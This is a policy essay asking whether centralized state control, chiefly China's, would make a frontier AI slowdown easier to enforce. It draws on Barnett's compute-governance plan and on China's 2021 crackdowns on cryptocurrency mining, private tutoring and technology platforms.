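# Whether centralized state control makes frontier AI slowdowns easier to enforce

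## What slowing frontier AI would require of a state

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the work of training their successors. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of that work, from a delay of a few weeks to a full halt. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for one. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, describes what would have to follow in the United States. The companies would need to agree on what counts as a slower pace and how to check that everyone kept to it. The government would then have to want the slowdown, remove legal barriers to cooperation between competitors, and impose it on any company that refused to join.

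A leadership that could order a slowdown would avoid many of those requirements. Some people therefore conclude that frontier AI would be easier to slow under centralized state control, meaning the power of a national leadership to direct firms, officials and researchers with few legal or electoral checks. They nearly always have China in mind.

### Who makes the claim

In late 2024, Max Tegmark told the American broadcaster CNBC that the Chinese government would have reason not to build artificial general intelligence, broadly AI that can outsmart humans, even if the United States did not exist, "because they want to be in control". Tegmark is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* reprints the interview. The motive he describes is regime security, a ruling group's interest in staying in power.

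Tegmark's evidence was a secondhand story about a meeting in early 2023, at which Elon Musk said he had warned Chinese officials that a superintelligence, not the Communist Party, would end up controlling China. By Tegmark's account, China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later. The timing proves little, because China already had rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and the new ones covered chatbots and similar public services, not building more capable models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC not to count on the Party limiting its own AI out of fear for its rule, since people had wrongly predicted the same about the internet. Schaefer expected Beijing to try to dominate the technology while restricting what it may do at home.

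Concern for regime security can lead a state either to slow frontier AI or to speed it up. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, listed six AI risks in September 2026 and put the threat to political and ideological security first. But the danger he described under that heading was hostile people using AI to spread rumors and stir up confrontation, which censors can fight without restricting training runs. Chen also singled out the hacking abilities of two American models, which gives China a reason to develop AI faster. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing dismissed the American calls for a slowdown that same week.

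Other arguments focus more on the Party's power than on its intentions. Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, argues that open societies have no institution with the authority to control frontier models. In Gardels's account, scientists' appeals there go unheeded, legislators are slow, and the public suspects that AI companies issue warnings to keep competitors out. The Communist Party does have that authority, and Gardels expects it to thwart any machine that threatens its dominance. This is persuasive about who can decide, but it is thin evidence that the Party will choose restraint, because Gardels relies on Chen's list, whose leading items concern what China's enemies might do with AI. A cruder version of the argument, which circulates online, emphasizes punishment. In this version, an American company may do anything that hasn't yet been banned, while a Chinese company that displeases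 the government risks closure and its managers risk jail.

The argument is older than the worry about AI. In 1974 the American economist Robert Heilbroner predicted that a worsening environment would bring war, famine and more authoritarian government, according to EBSCO's *Heilbroner Predicts Growth Limits*. Kirkus Reviews' notice of his book, *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect*, describes the choice it offered as collapse or austerity enforced by an authoritarian government. William Ophuls, a political scientist and former diplomat, made a similar argument in the same decade. By 2010 this view was known as authoritarian environmentalism. The political scientist Mark Beeson, who analyzed it cautiously, called it a "dispiriting" possibility that Asia's authoritarian regimes would cope better with environmental pressure than some of its democracies. He also thought that countries with limited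 state capacity would struggle, and state capacity matters as much for slowing AI.

Beeson (2017), in *Coming to Terms with the Authoritarian Alternative*, discusses China, which is one of the largest emitters of greenhouse gases and also the biggest investor in renewable energy. Both facts fit a state that is good at directing investment. A slowdown would require the state to refrain from building something, which is a different skill.

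Some critics reject the idea that governments can steer such changes. Horváth and Lovasz (2025), in *Against eco-authoritarianism and ecomodernism*, consider the environmental version of this idea a fantasy. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous systems are escaping the control of law and the state altogether, and that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable because they too pursue growth and build AI into their own administration. If so, the type of regime hardly matters. But Veitch's argument is about AI systems that already act on their own, and training new ones still takes buildings full of chips that officials can find.

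The more practical objections accept that such a state can give orders but doubt that it will give the right ones, or that anyone abroad will believe it has. Officials who fear their superiors hide bad news, and critics outside the government are punished for speaking out. Lawfare reported that when Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned about state surveillance, authorities deleted the posts and suspended the professor's social media account. A government may also be reluctant to hold back a national champion, a firm it supports because it relies on that firm to compete with foreign rivals.

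### What a serious slowdown involves

How much this matters depends on what the state would have to do. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out a plan in some detail. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organization that favors stopping the most dangerous AI development, so the plan is demanding.

One way to slow frontier AI is for governments to limit training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, and ban any training run above the limit. To enforce the ban, they gather every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into data centers where the hardware is monitored for forbidden training. They track chip production so that new chips go only to these sites. They also restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on making general-purpose models more capable or on spreading one training run across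 many small sites. Each government lets the others verify that it is doing all this. People may keep using existing AI models.

Barnett argues that a government that wanted only to slow or steer AI development would need largely the same apparatus. That seems right, because officials cannot limit a company's pace of development without a way to measure it.

A slowdown is easier to enforce because most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers, and a small number of factories make virtually all the high-end chips. Smuggled chips are harder to find, as are chips in military facilities that no government wants to open to inspectors.

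Waiting makes the job harder, mainly because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a capability requires C compute today and the yearly factor is r, it will require C/rᵗ after t years. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train now. At a factor of 3, 100 of the same chips could train it in the same time after a little more than six years. At a factor of 60, they could do so after about twenty months. The large cluster needs its own power supply and is visible in satellite images, while 100 chips fit in an ordinary server room.

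So a limit that works in its first year has to be lowered later, and inspectors must watch more sites. The estimates also vary so widely that a government cannot tell whether it has two years or six. Barnett finds no clear indicator of a point of no return and therefore wants governments to build the monitoring before they have decided whether to use it. The research limits are meant to slow the decline, but they cannot make a public method secret again.

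The other reason not to wait is that models are hard to control once released. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few. Once thousands of people have downloaded a dangerous model, a government would have to police every small cluster in the world to keep them from using it.

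Keeping the model private solves only part of the problem, because training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and saved checkpoints, and nobody yet knows how a developer could prove to a foreign government that it had deleted them all. Barnett concludes that restraint should begin before a dangerous model exists.

The effect of an order also depends on what the government stops. The simplest order to give is to cut off access to a model. The company turns off the service and customers notice at once, but the company can restore it the next day because it still has the trained model. Such an order may protect the public from misuse, but it does little to slow development, especially if the company's own researchers keep using the model to build its successor.

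Stopping a training run slows development itself. To do this, officials need to know which data center is doing the training and be able to distinguish training from ordinary use of a model. They also have to keep watching, because engineers can resume from the last saved checkpoint once monitoring stops.

Stopping research is harder still, because it means keeping people from developing and sharing ideas. A government might be able to shut down a chatbot quickly without knowing how to stop its engineers from designing a better one. Fairly few people can advance the frontier so far, and Barnett suggests that governments could keep track of them and interview them regularly about their work. This would stop working if the researchers moved to a country that won't cooperate, or if AI systems took over the research. Even so, a slowdown lasting more than a few months would probably require some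 limits on research.

### Five steps and two kinds of power

Whatever the regime, a slowdown has to get through five steps.

1. Learning of the danger. Somebody has to pick up a safety signal, meaning early information that a technology or event is dangerous, and get it to people who can act. Barnett wants companies to report capabilities and incidents by law, with protection for whistleblowers, because otherwise a developer could train and release a dangerous model before officials knew that it existed.
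2. Deciding. Leaders have to accept the cost to growth, to military strength and to firms they may have spent years promoting.
3. Enforcing. Officials have to find the chips, the training runs and the people, and make the order stick.
4. Keeping the restraint in force. The order has to survive lobbying, evasion, a change of leaders and the falling cost of training.
5. Being believed by rivals. Governments will probably accept a long restraint only if they are confident that their competitors are keeping to it too, whether they learn this from inspectors, satellite images or supply-chain records.

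A state can be strong at one of these and weak at another. The sociologist Michael Mann gave the classic explanation in a 1984 essay that distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is a leadership's ability to make decisions without negotiating with society. Infrastructural power is a state's ability to carry out its decisions throughout its territory. An ancient emperor could have a courtier killed on a whim but could not tax every subject's income. A modern democracy deducts income tax from wages before workers are paid, but it needs a court's permission to keep anyone in prison.

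Despotic power helps most with deciding, and Gardels finds it missing in the West. Enforcing a compute limit takes infrastructural power, such as a register of chips, inspectors who understand what the chips are doing, electricity records, and customs officers who do not take bribes. People disagree about China partly because it has a lot of both kinds of power, which makes it hard to tell which one explains Beijing's successes.

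Where routine administration is too weak or too slow, leaders can fall back on campaign-style enforcement, a short, intense drive that mobilizes officials at every level to meet one central target. Because their careers depend on the result, local officials drop other work and sometimes do more than they were asked. In November 2014 the authorities closed factories and took cars off the roads in and around Beijing to clear the air for a summit of Pacific leaders. The sky turned blue, but the smog returned after the summit. A similar campaign might well stop a training run, but a compute limit that has to hold for years and tighten every year seems closer to tax collection, which depends on routine administration.

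A democracy can also be an interventionist state, meaning one that directs industry closely. In February 1942, about two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, American factories stopped making civilian cars on the orders of the War Production Board, a federal agency that President Roosevelt had created the month before. They did not resume until 1945. The United States still had its courts and its opposition party, and it held congressional elections in November 1942.

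These steps were unusually easy when the United States halted civilian car production after Pearl Harbor. The attack had made the danger plain, and the war left the government little choice. Enforcement was simple because a handful of companies ran the big plants, and those companies lost little by obeying because the government bought tanks, trucks and aircraft engines from the same plants. The government also didn't have to prove to Germany or Japan that car production had stopped. Frontier AI similarly depends on a few companies with large, visible data centers, and under Barnett's plan they could keep selling their existing models. But no attack has made the danger of AI plain, and a government that held back its own companies would want proof that its rivals were doing the same.

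## China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021 China banned cryptocurrency mining, which is about as close as any government has come to enforcing a limit on computing power. The computers were mining Bitcoin, a digital currency that no central bank issues. Mining computers guess numbers until one finds a number that entitles its owner to add the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and receive new coins. The combined speed of this guessing, called the hashrate, is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second. Each guess uses a little electricity, so miners go where power is cheap.

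For years most bitcoin miners operated in China. The country had 75.5 percent of the world's hashrate in September 2019, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, by Michel Rauchs of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2021). Some Chinese local governments offered miners tax breaks and cheap electricity. Miners also moved with the seasons. During 2020 Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 percent to 61.1 percent as the rains brought cheap hydropower, while the share of Xinjiang, where mines ran mainly on coal, fell from 55.1 percent to 9.6 percent. Because these miners already trucked their machines across the country every year, they were well prepared to move abroad. By April 2021, before the ban, China's share of world mining had already dropped to 46 percent as the industry grew in the United States and Kazakhstan.

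### How the government shut the mines

On May 21, 2021, a financial committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, met under Vice-Premier Liu He and issued an instruction to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin." The official summary, gov.cn's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), is mostly about monetary policy, small businesses and the exchange rate, and the instruction comes at the end of a sentence about small banks. According to the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*, the State Council had never targeted mining companies before.

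China banned cryptocurrency mining partly because of coal. Fortune's *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?* (2021), a Bloomberg report, describes how officials concluded that the industry's electricity use was raising demand for coal in some regions. That encouraged illegal coal mining, which endangered lives and undercut Xi Jinping's climate goals. So the leadership learned of the problem from electricity and coal use, which officials track anyway. The decision still took time, as planners had proposed phasing out cryptocurrency mining in 2019 and then dropped the idea.

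The provinces acted before they had national rules to apply. Inner Mongolia had begun closing mines that spring. It opened a platform where the public could report miners. Within days of the committee's statement, it also proposed tough penalties for the companies involved, as Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) describes. Qinghai, Xinjiang and Yunnan followed in June. Later that month, Sichuan officials said they had found 26 suspected mining projects and would close any they confirmed, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021). Sichuan's miners relied heavily on hydropower, so coal cannot have been the only concern.

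The government issued national rules on September 24, four months after the committee's statement and well after the big mines had closed. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, published a notice on mining, and the central bank published one on trading. This order is typical of a campaign, in which the leadership gives a signal, provinces compete to respond, and formal rules follow.

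Electricity was the obvious means of enforcement, because large mines use a lot of power and state companies run China's grid. The planning agency's notice forbade power companies to supply miners, banned new mines and cut off public and financial support for them, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Zhejiang province added punitive electricity prices in February 2022, according to PYMNTS's *China’s Zhejiang Province Hikes Electric Rates for Crypto Miners*.

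The government also restricted financial services for cryptocurrency. On June 21 the central bank summoned several state-owned banks and the payment service Alipay and told them to enforce the existing rules strictly, according to Baker McKenzie's *China's actions are dragging down bitcoin prices* (2021). The People's Bank of China's *The PBC had a regulatory talk with banks and payment institutions* (2021) records their promise to cut off funding for speculative trading. Haynes Boone's *China Intensifies Regulations on Cryptocurrency Trading and Mining* (2021) explains that the central bank's September notice then outlawed related services, including the exchange of cryptocurrency for ordinary money. This also hurt miners, who have to sell coins to pay their electricity bills. Courts refused to uphold mining contracts, which left a miner with little recourse if a warehouse owner kept the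 machines.

Local officials had career reasons to enforce the ban. The planning agency made the ban on new mines one of its criteria for assessing local governments' energy saving. The Communist Party also made an example of Xiao Yi, a former party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, by expelling him in November 2021, partly for supporting mining companies. A court jailed Xiao for life in 2023 for taking bribes and abusing power.

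Even so, inspectors had to search for mines, some of which passed themselves off as cloud computing businesses or data centers, the news site Huanqiu reported in *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”*. In *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022), the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told data center operators to inspect their own sites, including what their customers were running, and to sign a pledge that they did no mining. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their credit record.

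Some of the offenders were state-owned companies. In November 2021, almost two months after the national notices, the planning agency was still warning such companies to stop mining and threatening them with higher power prices, according to Bloomberg's *China Warns State Firms on Crypto Mining, Mulls Punitive Steps*. State ownership evidently did not guarantee that the government knew what was running on a company's servers, or that managers would give up the income when Bitcoin was near a record price.

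### How much mining stopped

According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), China's reported hashrate fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 30.47 EH/s in September, or 22.29 percent of the world total. China's share was still 21.11 percent in January 2022.

The zero and the jump are both somewhat doubtful because of how researchers locate the machines. Most miners join pools, which combine their guessing and share the rewards. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, three or four pools look up the internet addresses of their miners and report how their hashrate is divided among countries. Those pools cover between 32 and 38 percent of the network, and the researchers assume the rest is spread across countries in the same way. Several of the pools used to have their headquarters in China, which may tilt the sample toward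 Chinese miners. Miners can also appear to be in another country if they connect through a virtual private network or another relay. Cambridge Judge Business School notes that Germany and Ireland appear in the data with 3.06 and 1.97 percent of world mining, although its researchers know of no significant mines in either country.

The researchers doubt that anyone could have found or built enough secret sites in a month to produce the September jump. They think it more likely that many Chinese miners never stopped, hid behind foreign relays during the worst of the crackdown, and switched to local relays once they felt safer. The miners had a financial reason to switch, because distant relays slow the connection, which reduces mining rewards.

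The published figures imply that the world total rose by about 16 EH/s, from 121 in August to 137 in September, while China's reported figure rose by more than 30. The rest of the world would therefore have had to lose over 14 EH/s in a month when miners who had left China were rushing to restart their machines abroad. If those 14 EH/s were in China all along, its true share in August was about 12 percent. This estimate rests on a partial sample, but it is more plausible than the reported zero.

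Most of the industry did shut down, however. The Bitcoin network's total hashrate can be worked out from how quickly miners add to the public record, so using a relay to hide a miner's location doesn't affect it. On June 27, 2021, the hashrate fell to a low of 57 EH/s, less than a third of its level at the end of that year, which was close to the level before the ban. Readings for a single day are noisy, but miners hiding their addresses would not have caused a drop that large.

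China got rid of most of its mines, but the machines went abroad. By early September the global hashrate had risen as much as 55 percent from its July low, according to Fortune's *That Bitcoin ‘hash crash’ that happened when China cracked down on mining?* (2021), and by December it had almost fully recovered. The United States' share of world mining rose from 16.8 percent in April 2021 to 37.84 percent in January 2022, with much of it in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky. Kazakhstan's share rose from 8.2 percent in April 2021 to 18.1 percent in August, before power cuts and an internet shutdown drove some miners offline. Cambridge Judge Business School cites research suggesting that the relocation made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse.

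### Why mining came back

The Cambridge sample stops in January 2022. Later estimates come mainly from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. Hashrate Index explains in *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* that it combines pool data with data on machine sales and the software miners install. Because the methods differ, a change from one series to the other may not be a real change in mining.

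Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reports that Hashrate Index put China's share of bitcoin mining at 14 percent at the end of October 2025, the third largest in the world. The data company CryptoQuant estimated 15 to 20 percent. Sales figures from Canaan, a large maker of mining machines, are harder to distort with a relay. Canaan earned 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024, and a source told Reuters that the share exceeded half in the second quarter of 2025.

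China's share of the network also understates the recovery, because the whole network had grown. Hashrate Index estimated China's computing power at 145 EH/s in late 2025, while its 46 percent share in April 2021 was probably 70 or 80 EH/s. Illegal miners in China were thus doing nearly twice as much computing as legal ones had done before the ban. Newer machines do more computing per unit of electricity, so the miners' power use had grown by much less, if at all. Efficiency gains would likewise allow more computing under any fixed limit on AI hardware or electricity.

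A miner in Xinjiang, whom Reuters identified only as Wang, attributed the comeback to surplus electricity. The region produces more than its power lines can carry away, and miners can make money by using the excess locally. Local governments short of cash had also built more data centers than they could fill. Miners bring in revenue by renting the idle space and buying the unwanted power, which gives local officials a reason not to enforce the ban strictly. Bitcoin's record price in October 2025 made mining more tempting as the memory of 2021 was fading. Beijing also never cut off the supply of hardware. Canaan told Reuters that developing, making and selling mining machines is legal in China.

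Another crackdown followed within weeks, but estimates of its size differ. Harper's *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (2025) reported that as much as 100 EH/s and at least 400,000 machines went offline in mid-December. The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) attributed only about 20 EH/s of the drop to China, because the steepest falls were in two pools that mostly serve North America. The lower figure fits better with Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), which estimated that China's hashrate fell from 145 to 125 EH/s between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026.

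On February 6, 2026, eight agencies replaced the central bank's 2021 notice with a new one. It kept the ban on new mines and the orders to find and close existing ones, according to *Key Takeaways from Notice No.42* (Liao, Xia and colleagues, 2026). By the third quarter, China's hashrate had fallen to about 115 EH/s, or 12.2 percent of the world total. The *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) for that quarter attributes the decline to continued enforcement in Xinjiang. But low prices may have contributed as much as enforcement, since the price of Bitcoin had halved and miners everywhere were unplugging old machines. China's hashrate fell by 4 percent that quarter, while the world's fell by 6.3 percent.

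### Comparing mining with AI training

Barnett put a frontier training run at 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so such a cluster draws 14 to 140 megawatts. Harper's figures work out to about 3.3 kilowatts per mining machine, so the same power would run about 4,300 to 43,000 machines.

At the 13 megawatts per EH/s implied by Harper's numbers, the remaining 115 EH/s of illegal mining in China would draw about 1.5 gigawatts, or more with older machines. That is over ten times the draw of a 100,000-chip cluster for frontier AI training. The Chinese state has failed to eliminate this load in five years, even though it controls the grid.

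Miners can evade the ban by spreading out their machines. The owner of 4,300 machines can put 43 in each of a hundred sheds. Each shed draws about 140 kilowatts, roughly the average use of a hundred American homes, and some can run on small off-grid power stations. The machines earn as much as they would in one building, since each guesses independently and needs only an ordinary internet connection.

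AI training loses far more efficiency than mining when it is split up, because the chips must repeatedly exchange updates to the model. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 chips among the same hundred sheds to train a model with a trillion parameters. If each parameter's update takes two bytes, every exchange means sending two trillion bytes out of each shed, which would take about four and a half hours at a billion bits a second. In a run with 10,000 exchanges, these transfers would take about five years, whereas the fast links inside a data center complete each exchange in seconds.

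This makes a large training run much easier to find than a mine of the same size, at least for now. If engineers could get equally good results with only 100 exchanges, the wait would shrink from five years to less than three weeks. Barnett proposes research limits to prevent that.

Small-scale evasion is also less useful in AI than in mining. A miner who hides a tenth of the machines still earns a tenth of the income, but a developer who hides a tenth of the chips needed for a frontier model gets a weaker model or waits a very long time. Miners can also switch off when an inspector approaches and lose only an hour's earnings. Philpot quotes Luxor's Ethan Vera as saying that AI computing can't yet power down instantly, as mines can. A developer can pause at a saved checkpoint, but the inspector would still find a building full of expensive chips. The supply of those chips is also narrower,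 although Chinese developers have gotten around American export controls through smuggling and by renting computing abroad.

Other differences make evasion easier for an AI developer. A Bitcoin mining machine can do almost nothing except mine, so an inspector who sees one knows what it is for. The chips that train a forbidden model can also run a permitted chatbot, so finding them proves little about whether the developer is breaking the rules. Miners also had to disguise their sites as data centers, which an AI developer would not need to do because it already operates one.

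The ban also didn't have to reach every miner to work. It had achieved much of its purpose even with 12 percent of the world's cryptocurrency mining still in China. But if a country had a million AI chips and inspectors lost track of 12 percent of them, the missing 120,000 would be enough for a frontier training run, provided someone could bring them together.

Foreign governments would have an even harder time. Bitcoin's public record lets anyone estimate how much mining happens worldwide, yet researchers still could not say how much of it was in China, and AI training leaves no such record. A rival that relied on internet addresses in August 2021 would have concluded that mining in China had stopped entirely, when perhaps an eighth of the world's mining was still there. Other countries did not demand inspections because their security did not depend on that number.

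Beijing also had little to lose by giving up mining. The planning agency said that the industry contributed little to the economy, and its notice required officials to distinguish mining from cloud computing and big data, which they were not supposed to harm. AI belongs with those protected industries. China's measures against private tutoring and technology platforms the same year are a better guide to how it treats companies that contribute more to the economy.

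## China's 2021 measures against private tutoring and technology platforms

In 2021 the Chinese government also cracked down on private tutoring and internet platforms, which mattered far more to the economy than mining. Private tutoring was a $100 billion business, and Alibaba, which runs China's biggest shopping sites, had recently been among the ten most valuable companies in the world. Neither industry managed to resist, but many tutors kept working in secret, and within a year and a half the government was trying to win back the internet companies.

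### The double reduction policy

On July 24, 2021, the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council issued the "double reduction" policy to reduce homework and private tutoring for pupils in grades 1 to 9. *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) traces official efforts to lighten pupils' workload back to 1988. Most of the earlier orders were too vague to monitor, and tutoring kept growing. The 2021 policy set specific limits, allowing schools to assign no homework in the first two grades and at most 90 minutes a day in grades 7 to 9. Companies could not teach school subjects on weekends or holidays, or in person after 8:30 p.m. on weekdays.

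The financial rules were harsher. Local authorities could not approve new companies to tutor children in school subjects, and existing ones had to register as nonprofits, according to China Daily's *New guideline set to reduce homework, tutoring burden on students* (2021). These companies could no longer raise money on stock markets at home or abroad, according to a summary by DIT, then Britain's trade department. The policy also barred foreign capital, including investment through the offshore structures Chinese companies use to list in New York.

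Shares in the leading tutoring companies fell by about 60 percent in a day. New Oriental, one of the largest, fell from a February high of $19.68 to $2.18, according to the USC US-China Institute. Duke University's *After School Tutoring Persists Despite “Double-Reduction” Policy* reports that the company dismissed about 60,000 people. Closing its classes cost nearly 20 billion yuan in refunds, severance pay and canceled leases, according to a statement quoted in Cornell Policy Review's *The Chinese Double Reduction Policy*.

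By early 2022 the number of tutoring businesses with physical premises had dropped from 124,000 to 9,728, and the number of online ones from 263 to 34, according to education ministry figures reported in *Number of tutoring institutions plummets* (Zou, 2022). The article also reported that all 25 listed companies had stopped teaching school subjects to primary and middle school pupils. Foreign investors had some evidence that did not come from the ministry. TAL Education, a rival of New Oriental, told its American shareholders that its revenue had fallen by 76.8 percent in the following financial year.

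The number of small centers is less certain. Liu and colleagues counted the tutoring businesses listed on a popular Chinese map app and found little decline. Some centers may have switched to art or sports, which the policy allowed, and some may have closed without anyone updating the map. Even so, the drop of more than 90 percent in registered businesses evidently does not mean that 90 percent of classrooms closed.

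The closures greatly reduced hiring and tax revenue. *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared cities with many school-age children, where the tutoring market was large, with cities that had fewer. It estimates that the policy eliminated more than three million job openings in four months and at least 11 billion yuan in value-added tax over 18 months. Arts and sports training also shrank despite government encouragement, partly because its owners often had tutoring businesses too. A leadership that had to face voters or negotiate with an industry lobby would have found it hard to impose such losses.

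### What families did instead

The policy closed tutoring companies but did not change the exams. After grade 9, pupils compete for places in academic high schools, and those who miss out go to vocational schools or leave education. Because places depend on a pupil's rank, a family that gives up tutoring puts its child at a disadvantage if other families continue in secret, and the government could not assure parents that others had stopped.

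The best evidence on the tutoring policy's effect comes from a national household survey run by Peking University. Because of Covid, the third round of interviews took place in two batches, one in the summer of 2021 and the other a year later, which allowed Wei (2024), in *减负政策的短期效果评估*, to compare pupils before and after the policy. In the first batch, 24 percent of pupils had taken outside lessons in school subjects during the previous year, compared with 17 percent in the second. By 2023 the figure was 14 percent. Wei estimated that the policy reduced participation by 8 percentage points when matching similar households, and by 6 points when following the same pupils over time. Neither method includes a comparison group of pupils unaffected by the policy, so the lockdowns of 2022 may account for part of the drop.

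Wei's figures also show that the largest fall came earlier. The share of pupils taking such lessons fell from 38 percent in 2017 to 24 percent in 2019, after an inspection drive that began in 2018 and ran for a year and a half. That campaign did not ban profits or cause a stock market sell-off.

Those who kept buying lessons paid more for them, about 11,900 yuan per tutored pupil in 2023 compared with about 10,100 yuan just before the policy. These figures divide average spending by the share of pupils who took part. When Wei split households into five income groups, only the second-richest group cut back by a statistically significant amount. *The Impact of the “Double Reduction” Policy on the Participation and Expenditure* (Pang, Xue and Xiao, 2024) used a different national survey and found that poorer and middle-status families had reduced their tutoring too, but it also found no significant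 effect at the top. In 2023 the biggest-spending quarter of households paid six times as much for academic tutoring as the bottom quarter, according to *《中国教育财政家庭调查报告（2023）》导论* (Wei, 2025).

Liu and colleagues reached a more damning result, that families spent more on tutoring where enforcement was stricter. In late 2023 they surveyed 10,120 mothers online about their children's tutoring since 2019. They measured how strictly each city enforced the policy by counting official documents and news articles that mentioned measures such as undercover visits and blacklists. Families in cities with stricter enforcement spent 18 to 62 percent more than families in the most lenient cities. Their children were 2 to 6.6 percentage points more likely to have a tutor, and most of the increase was in individual lessons, which inspectors have trouble finding. The poorest quarter of families did not increase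 their spending, and their children fell in the class rankings.

The two surveys disagree about whether tutoring went up or down. Wei's is the better guide to the national trend because interviewers returned to a broad sample of urban and rural households, though some families may have been reluctant to tell them about illegal lessons. Liu and colleagues surveyed mothers online, who were better educated than average and had to recall four years of spending. The link between enforcement and tutoring could partly exist because officials inspected most where tutoring was already spreading. Most likely, fewer children now have tutors, while the families most determined to compete have moved to private lessons and pay more for them.

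By 2023 a black market in tutoring had emerged, according to Bloomberg's *China’s $100 Billion Tutoring Ban Backfires, Spawning Black Market* (2023). Parents now needed connections as well as money to find a tutor, the South China Morning Post reported. *Priced In or Bet On?* (2026), a study of Seoul's cram schools, cites research showing that the policy raised home prices in the best school districts of one Chinese city, and interprets this as competition moving into housing. Sales of learning tablets and similar devices doubled between 2020 and 2023, to 51.2 billion yuan, and family spending on education did not fall overall, according to a report summarized by Caixin Global (2026).

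South Korea has also restricted private tutoring, under both a dictatorship and a democracy. The military ruler Chun Doo-hwan banned most of it in 1980, but it continued in secret. The Constitutional Court struck down the ban in 2000, after the country had become a democracy. *Priced In or Bet On?* cites research finding that later curfews on cram schools did not reduce the time or money that families spent on tutoring. The dictatorship could impose a far stricter rule than the democracy, but neither could eliminate parents' demand for tutoring.

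### How enforcement faded

Liu and colleagues write that local officials took the policy very seriously at first, but some later grew less vigilant. In early 2024 the central government had to issue another notice demanding vigorous enforcement. By that autumn the central government itself seemed to be relaxing enforcement. Hall and Chen (2024), in *China’s private tutoring firms emerge from the shadows after crackdown*, cited eight people in the industry and two analysts who said that policymakers were tacitly letting tutoring companies grow again to create jobs.

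The consultancy Trivium China (2024) had warned against that conclusion two months earlier. It argued that small tutors survive because policing them takes a lot of resources, and that large listed companies could not operate the same way. Both accounts can be right. The government never repealed the policy, but it was less willing to enforce it once the economy slowed.

Five years on, tutoring businesses are still evading the restrictions. Lianhe Zaobao's *教培换了马甲再上阵* (2026) describes some that have come back disguised as after-school care. At a meeting in October 2026, the education ministry urged provincial officials to make enforcement routine and lasting, according to China Education Daily's *教育部召开全国深化“双减”推进会* (2026), which suggests that it was not yet either. On December 2, the central offices of the Party and the State Council once again ordered strict control of tutoring in school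 subjects, Jiemian News (2026) reported.

### Ant, Alibaba and Didi

The campaign against technology platforms began before the tutoring policy, with Ant Group. Ant runs the payment app Alipay, and by 2020 it was also arranging huge numbers of small loans. It put up only about 2 percent of the money, and banks carried most of the risk. In early November 2020, Ant was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history.

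On October 24, Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, accused Chinese banks of having a pawnshop mentality and regulators of stifling innovation in a speech in Shanghai. Nine days later, regulators summoned Ma and published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30 percent of the loans they issued jointly with banks. The next day, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing, two days before trading was due to start. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had personally ordered the halt. The financial danger was real, but the timing suggests that Ma's defiance also influenced the decision.

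In December 2020 the competition regulator began investigating Alibaba for forcing merchants to sell only on its sites. In April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. The fine was a Chinese record, but it equaled 4 percent of Alibaba's 2019 domestic sales and roughly an eighth of its reported profit for the latest financial year. Alibaba's shares rose on the next trading day because investors had feared a harsher penalty.

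Didi, China's dominant ride-hailing company, went public in New York on June 30, 2021, raising $4.4 billion, reportedly after the internet regulator had suggested that it wait. Two days later the regulator opened a cybersecurity review, and two days after that it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi could not sign up new users for a year and a half. It left the New York exchange in June 2022, and the following month the regulator fined it 8 billion yuan for breaking data laws.

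WilmerHale's *China Releases “Double Reduction” Policy in Education Sector* (2021) notes that the tutoring policy appeared three weeks after the Didi review began. According to Reading the China Dream's *Youthology on Double Reduction*, many commentators saw the policy as part of the same campaign against companies that the Party thought were becoming too powerful. Online tutoring companies had raised billions of dollars during the pandemic, and one official aim of the policy was to curb the "disorderly expansion of capital," a phrase the leadership also used about the platforms.

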